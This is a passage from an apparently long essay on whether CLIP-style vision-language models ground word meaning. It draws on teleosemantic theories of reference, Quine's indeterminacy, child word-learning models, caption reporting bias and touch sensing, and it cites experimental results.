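Only the pairing matters in any single training step, but people can usually see what they are captioning, so the second row is much rarer than the first. If people had attached the word "dog" to pictures at random, detecting dogs would not have helped CLIP match captions to pictures, and training would not have produced a state that detects them. CLIP has such a state partly because captions containing "dog" usually accompany pictures of dogs. Its having that state therefore already depends on how the world is, which seems close to meeting the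 selection requirement.

Fine-tuning doesn't reward truth directly either. It rewards answers that people *judge* to be true, so if they all share a false belief about dogs, the model learns it. Cojocariu therefore objects that a language model's connection to the world depends on the people who rate it. A frog that strikes at pellets goes hungry whatever anyone thinks, but a chatbot faces no such consequence independent of people's judgments.

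If raters' judgements are an acceptable link to the world, it is hard to see why caption writers' observations should not be. The link is looser in CLIP's case, though, because raters are instructed to consider truth and they assess the model's own answers, whereas people write captions for all sorts of reasons and never see what CLIP does with them. Engineers tend to keep the trained models that label test photographs most accurately, which adds some selection for correct labels, although it selects whole models rather than particular states. All this supports the revision's "doubtful" better than the 2023 text's "fail".

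### What a model of Othello learns

Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that training can select for something other than its explicit target. Their example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only to predict the next move in written records of the board game Othello, with no built-in knowledge of the board or the rules. Researchers found that it had developed an internal representation of the board, and work on such models indicates that these representations affect their predictions. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively suggest that tracking the board is the most efficient way to predict moves. If so, training would have selected the model's states for carrying information about the game and not merely about the notation.

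The same reasoning seems to apply to CLIP. It is explicitly trained to match images with captions, but detecting dogs, whatever their breed or pose, is an efficient way to find the right captions for thousands of different dog photos. If training a model to predict notation can select for states about a board, anyone who denies that training it to match captions can select for states about dogs needs to explain why.

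One possible explanation is that predicting legal moves depends more completely on the board than matching captions depends on the dog. A complete record of moves determines where every disc is, and the position determines which moves are legal, so a model that tracks the board has everything it needs to predict them. A photograph doesn't determine whether it shows a real dog, since a good enough toy could produce the same pixels. A dog doesn't determine the caption either, and people also write "dog" under cartoons, signs and book covers. A state that responded only to dogs would therefore match captions less well than one that also responded to the printed word.

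The Othello argument makes it reasonable to think that CLIP's states are about more than pixels. But the training favours states that are about something broader than dogs.

### Dogs, photographs or captions

Suppose that CLIP's "dog" vector is about something. It could be about dogs, about photographs of dogs, or about photographs that people caption "dog". These readings can agree completely about what CLIP does and still disagree about which of its matches are errors. Suppose CLIP gives "dog" the highest score for each of these pictures:

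| Picture | If the vector is about dogs | If it is about photographs of dogs | If it is about photographs people caption "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plush dog | Error | Error | Correct, if people usually write "dog" |
| A framed photo of a dog | Error, if the dog has to be in front of the camera | Correct, if a photo of a photo counts | Correct, if people usually write "dog" |
| A sign with the word "dog" | Error | Error | Correct, if people usually write "dog" |

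Dretske discussed a similar puzzle about ocean bacteria that need water with little oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down to suitable sediment. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to water with too much oxygen, which kills them. The magnets have misrepresented something if they represent where there is little oxygen, but not if they represent the direction of the local magnetic field. Evolution selected them for both, since the bacteria find water with little oxygen by following the field.

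Dretske suggested that a creature represents the more distant thing if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because only the distant thing is then common to all of them. CLIP's image encoder has several ways to identify "dog", including from photographs taken at every angle, drawings and printed words. But some of those ways involve no dog, and they have the caption in common. CLIP also learns no new ways once its training ends.

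Millikan's theory also supports the view that the vector is about captions rather than dogs. On this theory, a signal is about whatever has to be true for the mechanism that uses it, its "consumer", to do its job in the usual way. The signal that makes a frog snap at a fly is about food rather than light, because the light from the fly doesn't feed the frog. In CLIP, the consumer is presumably the comparison of vectors, whose job during training is to find the caption that came with the picture. For a "dog" vector to help with that, the picture has to be one that people caption "dog". A dog in front of the camera helps only because it makes such a caption likely.

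CLIP also does very little with its vectors that could make them refer to dogs rather than to pictures of dogs. *Teleosemantics* describes monkeys that run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up when they hear an eagle alarm and look down when they hear a snake alarm. These responses determine what each alarm represents, because each response suits a particular danger. CLIP's ranking of a list of texts suits dogs, toy dogs and pictures of dogs equally well.

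In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory reaches a similar conclusion about vectors learned from text. Using a consumer-based theory, Mallory argues that the vectors' descriptive contents are facts about the contexts in which words appear. CLIP's contexts are photographs, so a natural extension of this view is that its "dog" vector describes the photographs that "dog" appears with.

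Neander's theory gives the best case that CLIP's vector for a picture of a dog refers to dogs. It requires that a state's content be one of its normal causes. The caption of a new photograph may not exist when CLIP processes the picture, so it can't cause the image vector, but the dog and the pattern of light both can. Neander chooses the dog, the more distant cause, if selection favoured responding to the pattern as a means of responding to the dog. CLIP came to respond to certain patterns because they came from dogs, which also led people to write "dog".

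A critic could reply that training favoured responding to the patterns as a way of finding captions, and that dogs only explain why the method worked. I think the critic's argument is slightly stronger. In any case, Neander's theory is about sensory representations, so it might cover CLIP's image encoder but doesn't obviously cover the vector for a piece of text.

Suppose that people online nearly always caption alligators "crocodile". CLIP would then match alligators with "crocodile" every time, and the reading in terms of captions would also have an awkward result, since it would count every match as right. Mendelovici (2016) calls consistently making the same mistake "reliable misrepresentation", and argues that theories which tie content to what a state tracks must allow for it but can't. Artiga agrees that selection-based theories can't account for clean cases of it, but doesn't consider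 this a problem for them.

CLIP is wrong about the alligators if its vector is judged by the meaning of the English word "crocodile", but it is unclear whether that standard applies to the vector. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that the contents of artificial networks are partly or wholly "alien" and don't match human concepts. CLIP's "dog" vector may be an example, if it is about a category that includes most pictures of dogs, some pictures of toys and many pictures of the printed word "dog".

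### An accidental copy

Theories that appeal to history have the odd consequence that two identical systems can differ in whether their states refer to anything. Philosophers usually illustrate this with Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that lightning happens to create in a swamp. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the equivalent for neural networks, a "swamp model". If a computer fault happened to produce a network with exactly the same weights as a trained one, the two would give the same output for every input. But no training would have selected the new network's states, so by the selection requirement they would refer to nothing.

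Anyone who thinks, as Rhee does, that reference consists in a pattern of behaviour will find this hard to accept, because the two networks behave identically. Shea's version of the theory is less strict, since a state can also get its function by having contributed to a system's survival. If people kept the accidental network running because its answers were accurate, its states could begin to represent things. The theory implies that no measurement of CLIP's vectors could settle whether they refer, because an accidental copy would pass every test that CLIP passes.

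### Doubts about any causal account

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for the right causal history at all. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wolfgang Stegemann argues that meaning requires intentionality, which causal relations can't capture. A thermometer's reading correlates with temperature, but the thermometer doesn't understand temperature, and Stegemann thinks more complicated causes make no difference in principle. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept the point about understanding, since they hold that a state can have content without its owner having a mind. They still disagree with Stegemann about whether content can come from causes and selection.

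An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes an older argument that thinking about something can't be a physical relation. The argument, often attributed to Franz Brentano but perhaps due to Roderick Chisholm, is that a physical relation holds only between things that exist, as when the sun shines on a garden, yet people can think about unicorns. The usual reply is that the idea of a unicorn combines ideas of things that do exist, such as horses and horns. That reply has well-known difficulties, but even if it failed, the argument would show at most that *some* reference isn't a physical relation, and a causal account of words for existing things, such as "dog", could still be right.

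Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. CLIP seems even less likely to have them than a chatbot. Cojocariu instead traces meaning to living things' encounters with their surroundings. On this view, a child already has a rich pattern of experience with cats before learning the word "cat", and the word attaches to that pattern. If either view is correct, CLIP's training could not have been enough to make its vectors refer to things, whether it rewarded pairing or truth.

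### Image vectors inside a language model

Many current systems pass the output of an image encoder to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. This changes the argument about selection, because developers can fine-tune the combined system on whether its answers are true of the picture, so that "there is a dog on the sofa" counts as wrong if the sofa is empty. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) already made an exception for multimodal models that build on a language model, because these can learn a task from examples in the prompt and could go through the same kind of fine-tuning as a chatbot.

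Whether the image vectors come to refer to what is in the picture depends on the theory of reference. True answers can directly select the image encoder's states if developers also adjust the encoder, but if they leave it frozen, only the language model's states change. Even then, the vectors could gain new content under Millikan's theory, in which content depends on the consumer, the system that uses the representation. The language model is a new consumer, and its task requires information about what is in the picture. The same vector could then be about captions in CLIP and about dogs in the larger system.

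The combined system can also use a sentence to pick out one object among several, which CLIP's image encoder can't do because it never receives the text. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this by giving models a picture and a query about particular objects in it, then training linear probes to tell from the model's internal representation of an object whether the query referred to that object. The probes' accuracy was near chance (50 per cent) in early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers. With no text, or with text that only described objects, it stayed at chance in every layer.

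So the model represents an object differently when the query refers to it. This is evidence that the model's states carry information about which object in a particular picture a phrase refers to, which a single CLIP vector for "dog" doesn't provide. It leaves open whether training selected for that information and whether the model uses it, since a probe can detect a difference that doesn't affect the answer. The next step would be to alter the representation and see whether the model's answer switches to a different object.

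## What captioned pictures leave undetermined

A caption is paired with a whole photograph, with nothing to mark which part a particular word is about. CLIP can learn this only from other pairs. Its training provides no way to request a better example or to change something in the scene and observe the result. If a fact about a word's meaning makes no difference to which pictures and captions occur together, training on more pairs will not make CLIP's vectors reflect it.

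### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave the best-known example of this problem in his 1960 book *Word and Object*. A linguist is studying an unfamiliar language when a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the speaker might have meant the grass, the running or the colour. Pointing doesn't help much, since anyone pointing at a rabbit is also pointing at its fur.

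More examples do help. Suppose the speaker uses the word on three occasions:

| Scene | Rabbit | Grass | Running | White | Attached rabbit parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A white rabbit runs across a lawn | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A brown rabbit sleeps on a lawn | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A brown rabbit runs across a kitchen | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Psychologists call this cross-situational learning. It also depends on occasions when nobody uses the word. The meaning "animal" would fit all three scenes, but speakers don't say "gavagai" when they see a horse, which is evidence against that meaning. In contrastive training, mismatched pairs provide this kind of evidence.

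One of Quine's alternatives to translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" is "attached rabbit parts". No photograph can rule it out, because every picture of a rabbit is also a picture of attached rabbit parts. Two meanings that fit exactly the same pictures have the same ideal scores in CLIP's training. The linguist could ask whether the ear and the tail belong to the same gavagai, but would first need to know which expression means "same". Quine argued that translating that expression differently could always make the odd reading fit the answers.

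The argument applies to people as much as to CLIP. Children also learn words from a limited number of examples, and few of us doubt that they use "rabbit" to mean rabbits rather than rabbit parts. If their word does refer to rabbits, something other than the pairings must determine that. It may be a tendency to take new words as names for whole objects, or the naturalness of classes that Lewis appeals to. The ordinary ambiguity between the rabbit and the grass is different, because experiments can test how well a learner resolves it.

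### Sixty-one hours with one child

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, using recordings from a head-mounted camera that a child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours they used cover about 1 per cent of the child's waking life. They paired the 37,500 transcribed utterances from these recordings with 600,000 video frames.

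Their model, CVCL (Child's View for Contrastive Learning), is similar to CLIP but smaller. Its image encoder was first trained on the child's video without any words. Contrastive training then matched each utterance with the frames recorded at the same time. The model had no built-in bias toward whole objects and no rule that different words have different meanings.

Vong and colleagues tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures. It chose the picture with the highest cosine similarity to the word. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. One test used frames from the child's recordings, with 22 categories such as "ball" and "crib". The other used 64 kinds of object photographed on a white background.

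| Model | Child's own frames | Objects on white |
|---|---|---|
| CVCL | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| CVCL with utterances and frames shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CVCL with an untrained image encoder | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Linear probe trained on labelled frames | 81.6% | 90.7% |

The shuffled version had the same words and pictures but scored close to chance, so CVCL's success must come from how they were paired. The model learned many words from noisy examples that didn't mark which object each word referred to.

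CVCL's score on the child's own frames, within about five points of CLIP's, overstates how close the two models are. CLIP is nearly perfect on clean photographs, so its low score on the home frames suggests that many of them are hard to label. A model can also do well on those frames by recognising one particular crib. The white-background test is better evidence of a general category, and there CVCL got more than half the trials right for only 16 of the 64 objects. The words for some of those objects, including "pizza" and "tricycle", had occurred just three times in training.

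"Hand" was one of the failures. People in the recordings mostly said it while the child was playing with sand, so the model matched "hand" to pictures of sand. This is a real case of the ordinary ambiguity Quine described, and more recordings of the same game would not have removed it. The model also had difficulty with "toy", because toys look so different from one another. Even a correct choice may rest on the wrong part of the picture. Maps of the image regions that most affected the score often highlighted the ball or the car, but sometimes missed the cat.

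The model learned passively from recordings of a child who actively turned towards things and picked them up. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that this activity contributed to the model's success. The child also had information that the camera missed. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* describes eye-tracking research in which infants who heard an object's name tended to look at a single object rather than many. But CVCL received typed words, whereas a child has to find the words in a stream of sound.

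### More children and fewer clear examples

In *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, Vong and Lake (2026) repeated the work with three children, including the original one. They used software to transcribe about 500 hours of video into 266,000 utterances, and trained separate models for each child. On a new test with 41 categories, again with four pictures per question, the best models for the three children scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent. The score of 51 per cent was for the original child, whose training and test frames came partly from the same videos.

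The result with one child was therefore replicated with the other two, at least for familiar surroundings. It was weaker for objects on a white background, where the original child's models scored 36 to 37 per cent and the other two children's averaged 30 and 28, not far above chance.

Vong and Lake suggest that the models differ because the children's recordings contain different numbers of clear examples. In the lowest-scoring child's videos, the parents often talked to each other about things that were not in view. Vong and Lake counted a pair as well matched if its CLIP similarity was above 0.24, and found 9,320 such pairs for the original child, 3,514 for the next and 3,223 for the last. These counts fall in the same order as the accuracies, but with three children that would happen by chance one time in six. The original child's recordings also had nearly three times as many well-matched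 pairs as the next child's, yet the model trained on them scored only two points higher.

Clear examples are rare in other homes too. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, applied the same threshold to recordings from 19 children. On average, only 12.64 per cent of utterances closely matched what was in view, though the average was about twice as high in some families as in others. Many of the other utterances were about absent things, such as cows that a child would see in Ohio. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because people could match some of the utterances that CLIP scored low to their frames.

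*Objects Before Words* (2026) separates the difficulty into finding when the named object appears and where it is in a cluttered frame. Its method finds candidate objects, tracks them for a short time around each utterance, and matches the utterance to the set of candidates rather than to one whole frame. This raised accuracy by 2.6 points over CVCL on a 15-category test, so some prior assumption about objects helps modestly.

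Other studies change how the model receives the recordings. CVCL went through its training data many times in random order, which no child can do. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports that a model can learn word meanings in a single pass through the video in its original order. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) pools footage from all three children but keeps only 138 of 478 hours, partly by removing clips that another image-text model scores as poor matches. That filter adds knowledge from outside the child's experience, so the result is weaker evidence of what the recordings alone can teach.

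Learning some words also makes others easier to learn. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* notes that the model by Aho and colleagues that uses known words to match new ones worked better when it learned words in roughly the order children do than when it learned them in random orders.

### What people leave out of captions

Web captions have a different problem, because people choose what to mention. In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) give the example of a yellow motor scooter and some yellow bananas. People call the scooter yellow but rarely mention the color of the bananas, because bananas are usually yellow. This tendency to omit what is obvious or unimportant is called reporting bias.

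Captions omit objects as well as colours. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research*, a 2015 review, examined 500 photographs in which people had labelled everything they could see. The photographs averaged 8.04 main objects, and a caption mentioned 2.7 of them on average.

Misra and colleagues treat a mention as the result of two things: whether something is in the picture, and whether people think it is worth mentioning. If nobody mentions what isn't there, then

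$$p(\text{mentioned}) = p(\text{present}) \times p(\text{mentioned} \mid \text{present})$$

Suppose 4.5 per cent of captions for banana photos include "yellow". That could be because 90 per cent of the bananas were yellow and people mentioned it 5 per cent of the time, or because 5 per cent were yellow and people mentioned it 90 per cent of the time. We can't tell which from the rate of mentions alone. Misra and colleagues train a network to estimate both factors separately, but they begin by assuming that people mention whatever is present and relax that assumption later in training.

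Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, point out that a colour looks much the same on different objects, so a model can learn "yellow" from pictures of scooters and recognise it on a banana. They expect "before" to be harder to learn, since a moment before a game looks nothing like a moment before an exam.

They searched LAION, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images, for words about position, number, negation and time. They then checked samples by hand to estimate how often the captions really described such things in the picture. They also tested five sizes of CLIP model trained on LAION:

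| | Share of captions | CLIP accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position ("left of", "under") | 0.1% | 26–31% | 25% |
| Number | 1.7% | 43–64% | 11% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 12–13% | 25% |
| Time ("before", "after") | 0.2% | 52–59% | 50% |

For comparison, the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2 per cent of the captions. Accuracy is well above chance only for number, the most frequent of the four, but the models may have trained on the counting pictures, which came from LAION. The score for negation is below chance because the models tend to ignore "not". Each wrong caption in that test negated something the picture showed, so a model that ignored the negation would score the wrong captions higher.

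Kamath and colleagues compared 32 models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data. More training clearly improved accuracy on ImageNet but did not improve results for position or time. Adding captions translated from other languages helped a little with negation and lowered the other three scores, so the omissions don't seem to be limited to English speakers.

People can supply the missing information if asked. When Kamath and colleagues gave people the instructions from an existing captioning project, 2 of 100 captions contained negation and 2 described a relation in time. When the instructions requested such details, 52 captions for the same pictures contained negation and 44 described a relation in time.

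It is less certain how far the omissions cause CLIP's errors. Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned a multimodal language model on data with many more examples of counting, and its accuracy rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent. Ordinary data raised it to 50.7, so the effect of the added examples was real but small. CLIP's training also does little to reward using a preposition, even when a caption contains one. The two explanations are compatible. People leave out "under" because naming the objects is usually enough, and CLIP's training rarely rewards using it for much the same reason.

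### Captions written by machines

Multimodal language models can write more complete captions. In *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2024) used one to recaption about 1.3 billion web images, which raised the average caption length from about 10 to 49 tokens. They then trained CLIP-style models on different mixtures of old and new captions.

| Captions in training | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet | Finding a photo's caption | Finding a caption's photo |
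|---|---|---|---|
| All original | 69.7% | 57.3% | 37.7% |
| 80% original, 20% machine-written | 69.2% | 61.5% | 42.2% |
| All machine-written | 36.0% | 53.0% | 34.1% |

Using a few machine-written captions improved the search for matching pairs, but replacing all the originals nearly halved accuracy on ImageNet. For example, one photograph's original caption was "Western Kingbird", while the new one described a small, gray and yellow bird with a black beak and left out its name. *ALIP* (2023) found a similar weakness and attributes it to coarse captions. On all but one of the datasets tested, a linear probe still worked about as well or better when the image vectors were trained with machine-written captions. The image encoder had evidently learned to tell the pictures apart, but the text encoder had not learned the names of what they showed.

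So people leave out what anyone can see, while captioning models leave out what they can't tell from the picture alone. The person who wrote "Western Kingbird" used knowledge from outside the picture, which is part of what makes web captions useful for grounding. This probably explains why mixing human and machine captions works well. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023) also got its best results by combining the two and discarding poor matches.

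The captioning model that Li, Tu and colleagues used receives its pictures through CLIP's image encoder, so it can't describe a difference that the encoder doesn't capture. Kamath and colleagues found that captions written by GPT-4 sometimes put an object on the wrong side of another. A longer machine caption may therefore add errors about the spatial relations that people leave out.

### The switch and the timer

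More complete captions would still leave open what causes what. Suppose someone takes 100 photographs of a switch on a wall, with the lamp out of the frame, and captions each one "the light is on" or "the light is off".

| | "The light is on" | "The light is off" |
|---|---|---|
| Switch up | 54 | 6 |
| Switch down | 4 | 36 |

Two different explanations produce the same table. In the first, the switch controls the light, but not quite reliably, so the light is on 90 per cent of the time when the switch is up and 10 per cent when it is down. In the second, the switch does nothing, and a hidden timer controls both the switch and the light. The timer keeps the switch up 60 per cent of the time, and turns the light on in 90 per cent of those periods and 10 per cent of the others.

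CLIP's ideal scores depend only on this table. For a photo with the switch up and the caption "the light is on", the score is

$$\ln\frac{0.54}{0.60 \times 0.58} = 0.44$$

whichever explanation is true. A million more photographs would make the estimate more precise without helping to choose between them.

The explanations come apart when someone moves the switch at a random moment. If the timer controls the light, moving the switch changes nothing, and the light is on as often as it is in general:

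$$p(\text{on} \mid \text{someone puts the switch up}) = 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

| How often the light is on | The switch moves the light | A timer moves both |
|---|---|---|
| In photographs with the switch up | 90% | 90% |
| In photographs with the switch down | 10% | 10% |
| After someone puts the switch up | 90% | 58% |
| After someone puts the switch down | 10% | 58% |

Causes matter for grounding because some words are partly about them. A light switch controls a light, a medicine treats an illness, and a brake slows a car. A model could label every photograph of a switch correctly and still have the same vectors in a world where no switch controlled a light.

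### Learning from other people's experiments

Recorded data can be richer than this table, because people flip switches and write about what happens. A caption such as "the lamp is on a timer and the switch does nothing" would answer the question directly. Most of us learned most of what we know about medicines similarly, from what other people report.

But a model has to be able to use such reports. People seldom put them in captions, judging by how rarely LAION's captions describe relations in time. CLIP is also bad at using word order, so it may hardly distinguish "the switch controls the timer" from "the timer controls the switch". A language model trained on ordinary text has more of these reports to learn from and is better at using word order.

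It also matters whether the model can tell which records followed an intervention. Suppose the timer is real, and we add 20 photographs taken just after someone put the switch down at a random moment. The light would be on in about 12 of them. In the combined table, the light would be on in 16 of the 60 cases with the switch down, or 27 per cent. A learner with only the totals could explain this by supposing that the switch controls the light less reliably than it seemed.

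Video can show the hand on the switch and what happens next, which would usually reveal that the switch is a dummy. But if the person always flips the switch at dusk, and the timer also turns the light on at dusk, the recording is as ambiguous as the photographs. Someone flipping the switch at noon would settle the matter, but a passive learner can't do this itself and depends on the recording including it.

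A model can nevertheless learn *how* to experiment from recordings. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen et al., 2023) describes an agent trained only to imitate an expert's recorded actions. The expert first changed variables to find out what affected what, then used the answer to reach a goal. When the agent could act for itself, it applied the same strategy and discovered causal links that had never occurred in its training data. The paper also reports that a language model could learn such strategies from a few examples in its prompt when the examples included explanations.

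This is a strong reply to the claim that passive training can yield only correlations. The difficulty with the switch remains, though, because the recordings were full of interventions and the agent still had to intervene to learn about a new system. CLIP's training data contains few records of experiments, and the trained model only scores image-text pairs, so it cannot run an experiment itself.

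### Whether pictures improve knowledge of words

Captioned pictures could still teach a model more about words than text alone does. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023) tested this in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* by training small models from scratch on the same captions, with and without the pictures. The datasets ranged from 4,300 to 2.1 million image-caption pairs.

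One group of models learned only to predict the next word of a caption. A CLIP-style group learned to match pictures with whole captions, and another learned to match each picture with the caption's words one at a time. This last group got no information about which words occur together, so anything it learned about meaning must have come from the pictures. Zhuang and colleagues compared the models' scores for how related two words are with people's ratings. They also tested whether a linear probe could read facts, such as that apples are edible, from the word vectors.

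With little data, the models that matched pictures with single words did better than the text-only models on both tests. This advantage was gone by the largest dataset, which contains about 32 million words of captions. Vong and colleagues cite an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, so a child would take about five to sixteen years to hear that many. The pictures therefore helped most when the amount of language was small even for a child.

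The pictures helped most with concrete words. The picture-trained models were worse at telling synonyms from opposites and nouns from verbs, and at judging how similar two verbs are. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that still photographs contain little information about actions.

More surprisingly, the models could not combine the two sources. CLIP-style training on whole captions worked much worse than training on single words. Another type of model, which predicts the caption's next word with the picture available, made nearly the same judgements as a text-only model. It apparently made little use of the picture when the neighbouring words were enough to predict the next one.

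Even when the picture-trained and text-only models agreed about equally well with people, they related words differently. In *Explainable Semantic Space by Grounding Language to Vision with Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning*, Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2021) found a similar change when they further trained BERT, a language model trained on text, to match captions with images. The main direction of variation in its word vectors now ran from abstract to concrete words, and that direction's correlation with people's concreteness ratings rose from 0.10 to 0.66. The vectors also predicted visible features better, such as whether something has wheels.

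Other work also finds that the benefit depends on the amount of text. *Language with Vision* (2022) reports substantial improvements for word vectors trained on small collections, but describes pictures as unnecessary for models trained on far more text than any person encounters. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes a contest for image-text models trained on at most 100 million words, with unlimited pictures. The contest tests them both on language alone and on tasks with images, because a model might gain one ability at the expense of the other. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) addresses that trade-off by combining models.

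In their experiments with the three children, Vong and Lake instead added a language task, predicting the next word, to some models that already learned by matching utterances with frames. This made little difference to how well the models matched nouns with pictures, but it brought their word similarities closer to people's judgements. The models therefore learned something about word similarity from predicting text that they had not learned from matching it with pictures.

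## Whether touch and other senses supply what pictures lack

Two rubber balls can look identical but differ in firmness. More photographs would not show which one is firmer, and better captions would help only if their writers had handled the balls. A touch sensor could measure the difference. The claim that touch carries information that pictures lack is therefore fairly easy to defend. A stronger claim is that touch links words to the world in a different way, so that a model with touch could have grounded words even if CLIP does not. Evidence that touch adds information does not necessarily support this stronger claim.

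### What a touch sensor records

Many touch sensors contain a camera. In GelSight, one of the best known, a soft gel covers a small camera and some lights. An object pressed against the gel dents it, the camera photographs the dents from inside, and software can calculate a height map from the shading. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Binding Touch to Everything* that images from different sensors look quite different because the gels and lighting differ.

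Other sensors measure pressure directly. *TouchBench* (Zeng, Kou and colleagues, 2026) uses a glove with 132 pressure-sensing points on the fingertips and palm and five sensors that measure how far the fingers bend.

Neither kind of sensor records everything a hand feels. A gel image shows the shape of a small patch of contact, but not the object's temperature or weight. The glove responds to the force needed to hold a bottle, but takes only about 98 readings a second, too few to capture vibrations faster than about 49 cycles a second.

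### Adding touch to the shared space

The usual way to add touch to a shared space comes from earlier work on sound. Recordings that combine many senses are rare, so *ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) paired each modality with images only. It kept a CLIP-style image encoder and text encoder frozen and trained a sound encoder to match soundtracks with video frames. The sound of barking then gets a vector near those of dog pictures, which are already near the vector for the word "dog". Without training on any pairs of sounds and texts, ImageBind classified sounds into 50 categories from text labels alone with 66.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 2.75 per cent for random guessing. A model trained on sounds with text labels reached 68.6 per cent.

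Yang and colleagues did the same for touch with their model UniTouch. Its contrastive loss is like CLIP's, but it matches gel images, instead of captions, to ImageBind's frozen vectors for photographs of the touched objects. Random batches made the task too easy, because the model could rule out many wrong answers from the style of a sensor's images, so they drew three quarters of each batch from a single dataset. Using only text labels, UniTouch named the right material for 52.7 per cent of the gel images in one dataset, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. It also predicted with 65.5 per cent accuracy whether a robot's grip would hold, compared with 52.3 per cent for chance.

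Touch training helps most with sensors included in the training data. *AnyTouch* (2025) reports that plain CLIP, without touch training, reached 52.96 per cent on the materials in that same dataset, presumably because the touch data are themselves images of a gel. Training on about a million touch samples raised this to 83.55 per cent. On two datasets from sensors absent from the training data, the gains were only about 5 and 2 points.

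Matching touch to pictures has a drawback if the aim is to supply what pictures lack. Suppose 2 per cent of the pairs in a dataset show identical-looking balls, half of them soft and half firm. The ideal contrastive score for a ball photo and a soft-ball reading is

$$\ln\frac{0.01}{0.02\times 0.01}=\ln 50=3.9$$

and the score for a firm-ball reading is the same. The loss therefore gives the touch encoder no reason to separate soft balls from firm ones. It rewards only the part of touch that a picture also indicates. That part has its uses: *Seeing Through Touch* (2026) matches touch readings to individual regions of a picture, so that the model can mark every area that would feel the same. But the difference between the two balls is exactly what a model needs touch for.

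Captions written by someone who had squeezed the balls would solve the problem, because "soft" would occur only with the soft readings. *A Touch, Vision, and Language Dataset for Multimodal Alignment* (2024) comes close to this. It introduces about 44,000 pairs of photographs and gel images, with words for how the surface feels, and trains a touch encoder to match both the pictures and the words. Without direct comparison between touch and words in training, accuracy at matching touch with words fell from 36.3 to 20.3 per cent, while accuracy at matching touch with pictures rose slightly, from 78.0 to 81.6 per cent.

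However, people labelled only a tenth of this dataset. GPT-4V, a model that takes pictures and text, wrote the other labels by predicting from the photographs how the surfaces would feel. Its predictions were wrong when the sensor hid the point of contact. The paper acknowledges that touch can be labelled accurately from vision only to a limited extent. Most of the "touch words" in the training data therefore describe how a surface would feel judging by its appearance, and a model can't learn from them that one of two identical-looking balls is softer.

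In the paper's main comparison, on a test that people had labelled, the touch encoder matched touch with the right words 36.7 per cent of the time, while CLIP matched the photographs with the same words 28.4 per cent. Touch may explain some of the difference, but the touch encoder had also trained on this dataset and its vocabulary, and CLIP had not.

### When the camera can't see the answer

Zeng and colleagues designed a cleaner test. Five people handled everyday objects while wearing the glove and a head-mounted camera. Some questions are about a property visible in the video, such as how full a transparent bottle is. Others are about the same sort of property when it is hidden, such as how full an opaque bottle is. If a model can answer the first kind but not the second, the failure is more likely due to missing information than to the difficulty of the task.

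Four current models compared pairs of video clips. They were right 66.4 per cent of the time when the property was visible and 49.8 per cent when it was hidden. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Zeng and colleagues summarised each glove recording as 34 numbers, such as peak force and contact area, and added them to the model's prompt as text. They also fine-tuned one of the models, always testing it on a person whose recordings were left out of its training.

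| Input for the hidden properties | Four models, no fine-tuning | One model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 49.8% | 67.4% |
| Touch as text | 68.7% | 69.4% |
| Video and touch as text | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Touch through a trained encoder | not tested | 53.5% |
| Video and touch through a trained encoder | not tested | 67.3% |

The trained encoder added nothing to the video. Zeng and colleagues had first trained it contrastively to match visual features, so we would expect it to fail if such training rewards only what touch and vision share. But they tested only one selected encoder on a fairly small dataset, and a better encoder might narrow the gap.

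Touch helped most where an object pushes back against the hand. In the fine-tuned model, it raised accuracy by 29.8 points for how well inflated a ball was, 17.0 for how full a pillow was and 16.1 for how full a bottle was. It didn't help with a vibrating phone, because the glove is too slow to register the vibration. It also made the model much less accurate on one comparison of hidden materials, though that comparison had only 24 pairs of clips. The model was much better at using touch to compare two objects than to judge one. Peak force can show which of two balls is firmer without showing whether either counts as firm.

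"Hidden" properties often leave visible traces, which may explain how the fine-tuned video model reached 67.4 per cent. Zeng and colleagues suspect that it used cues such as the thickness of a stretched bundle of elastic bands.

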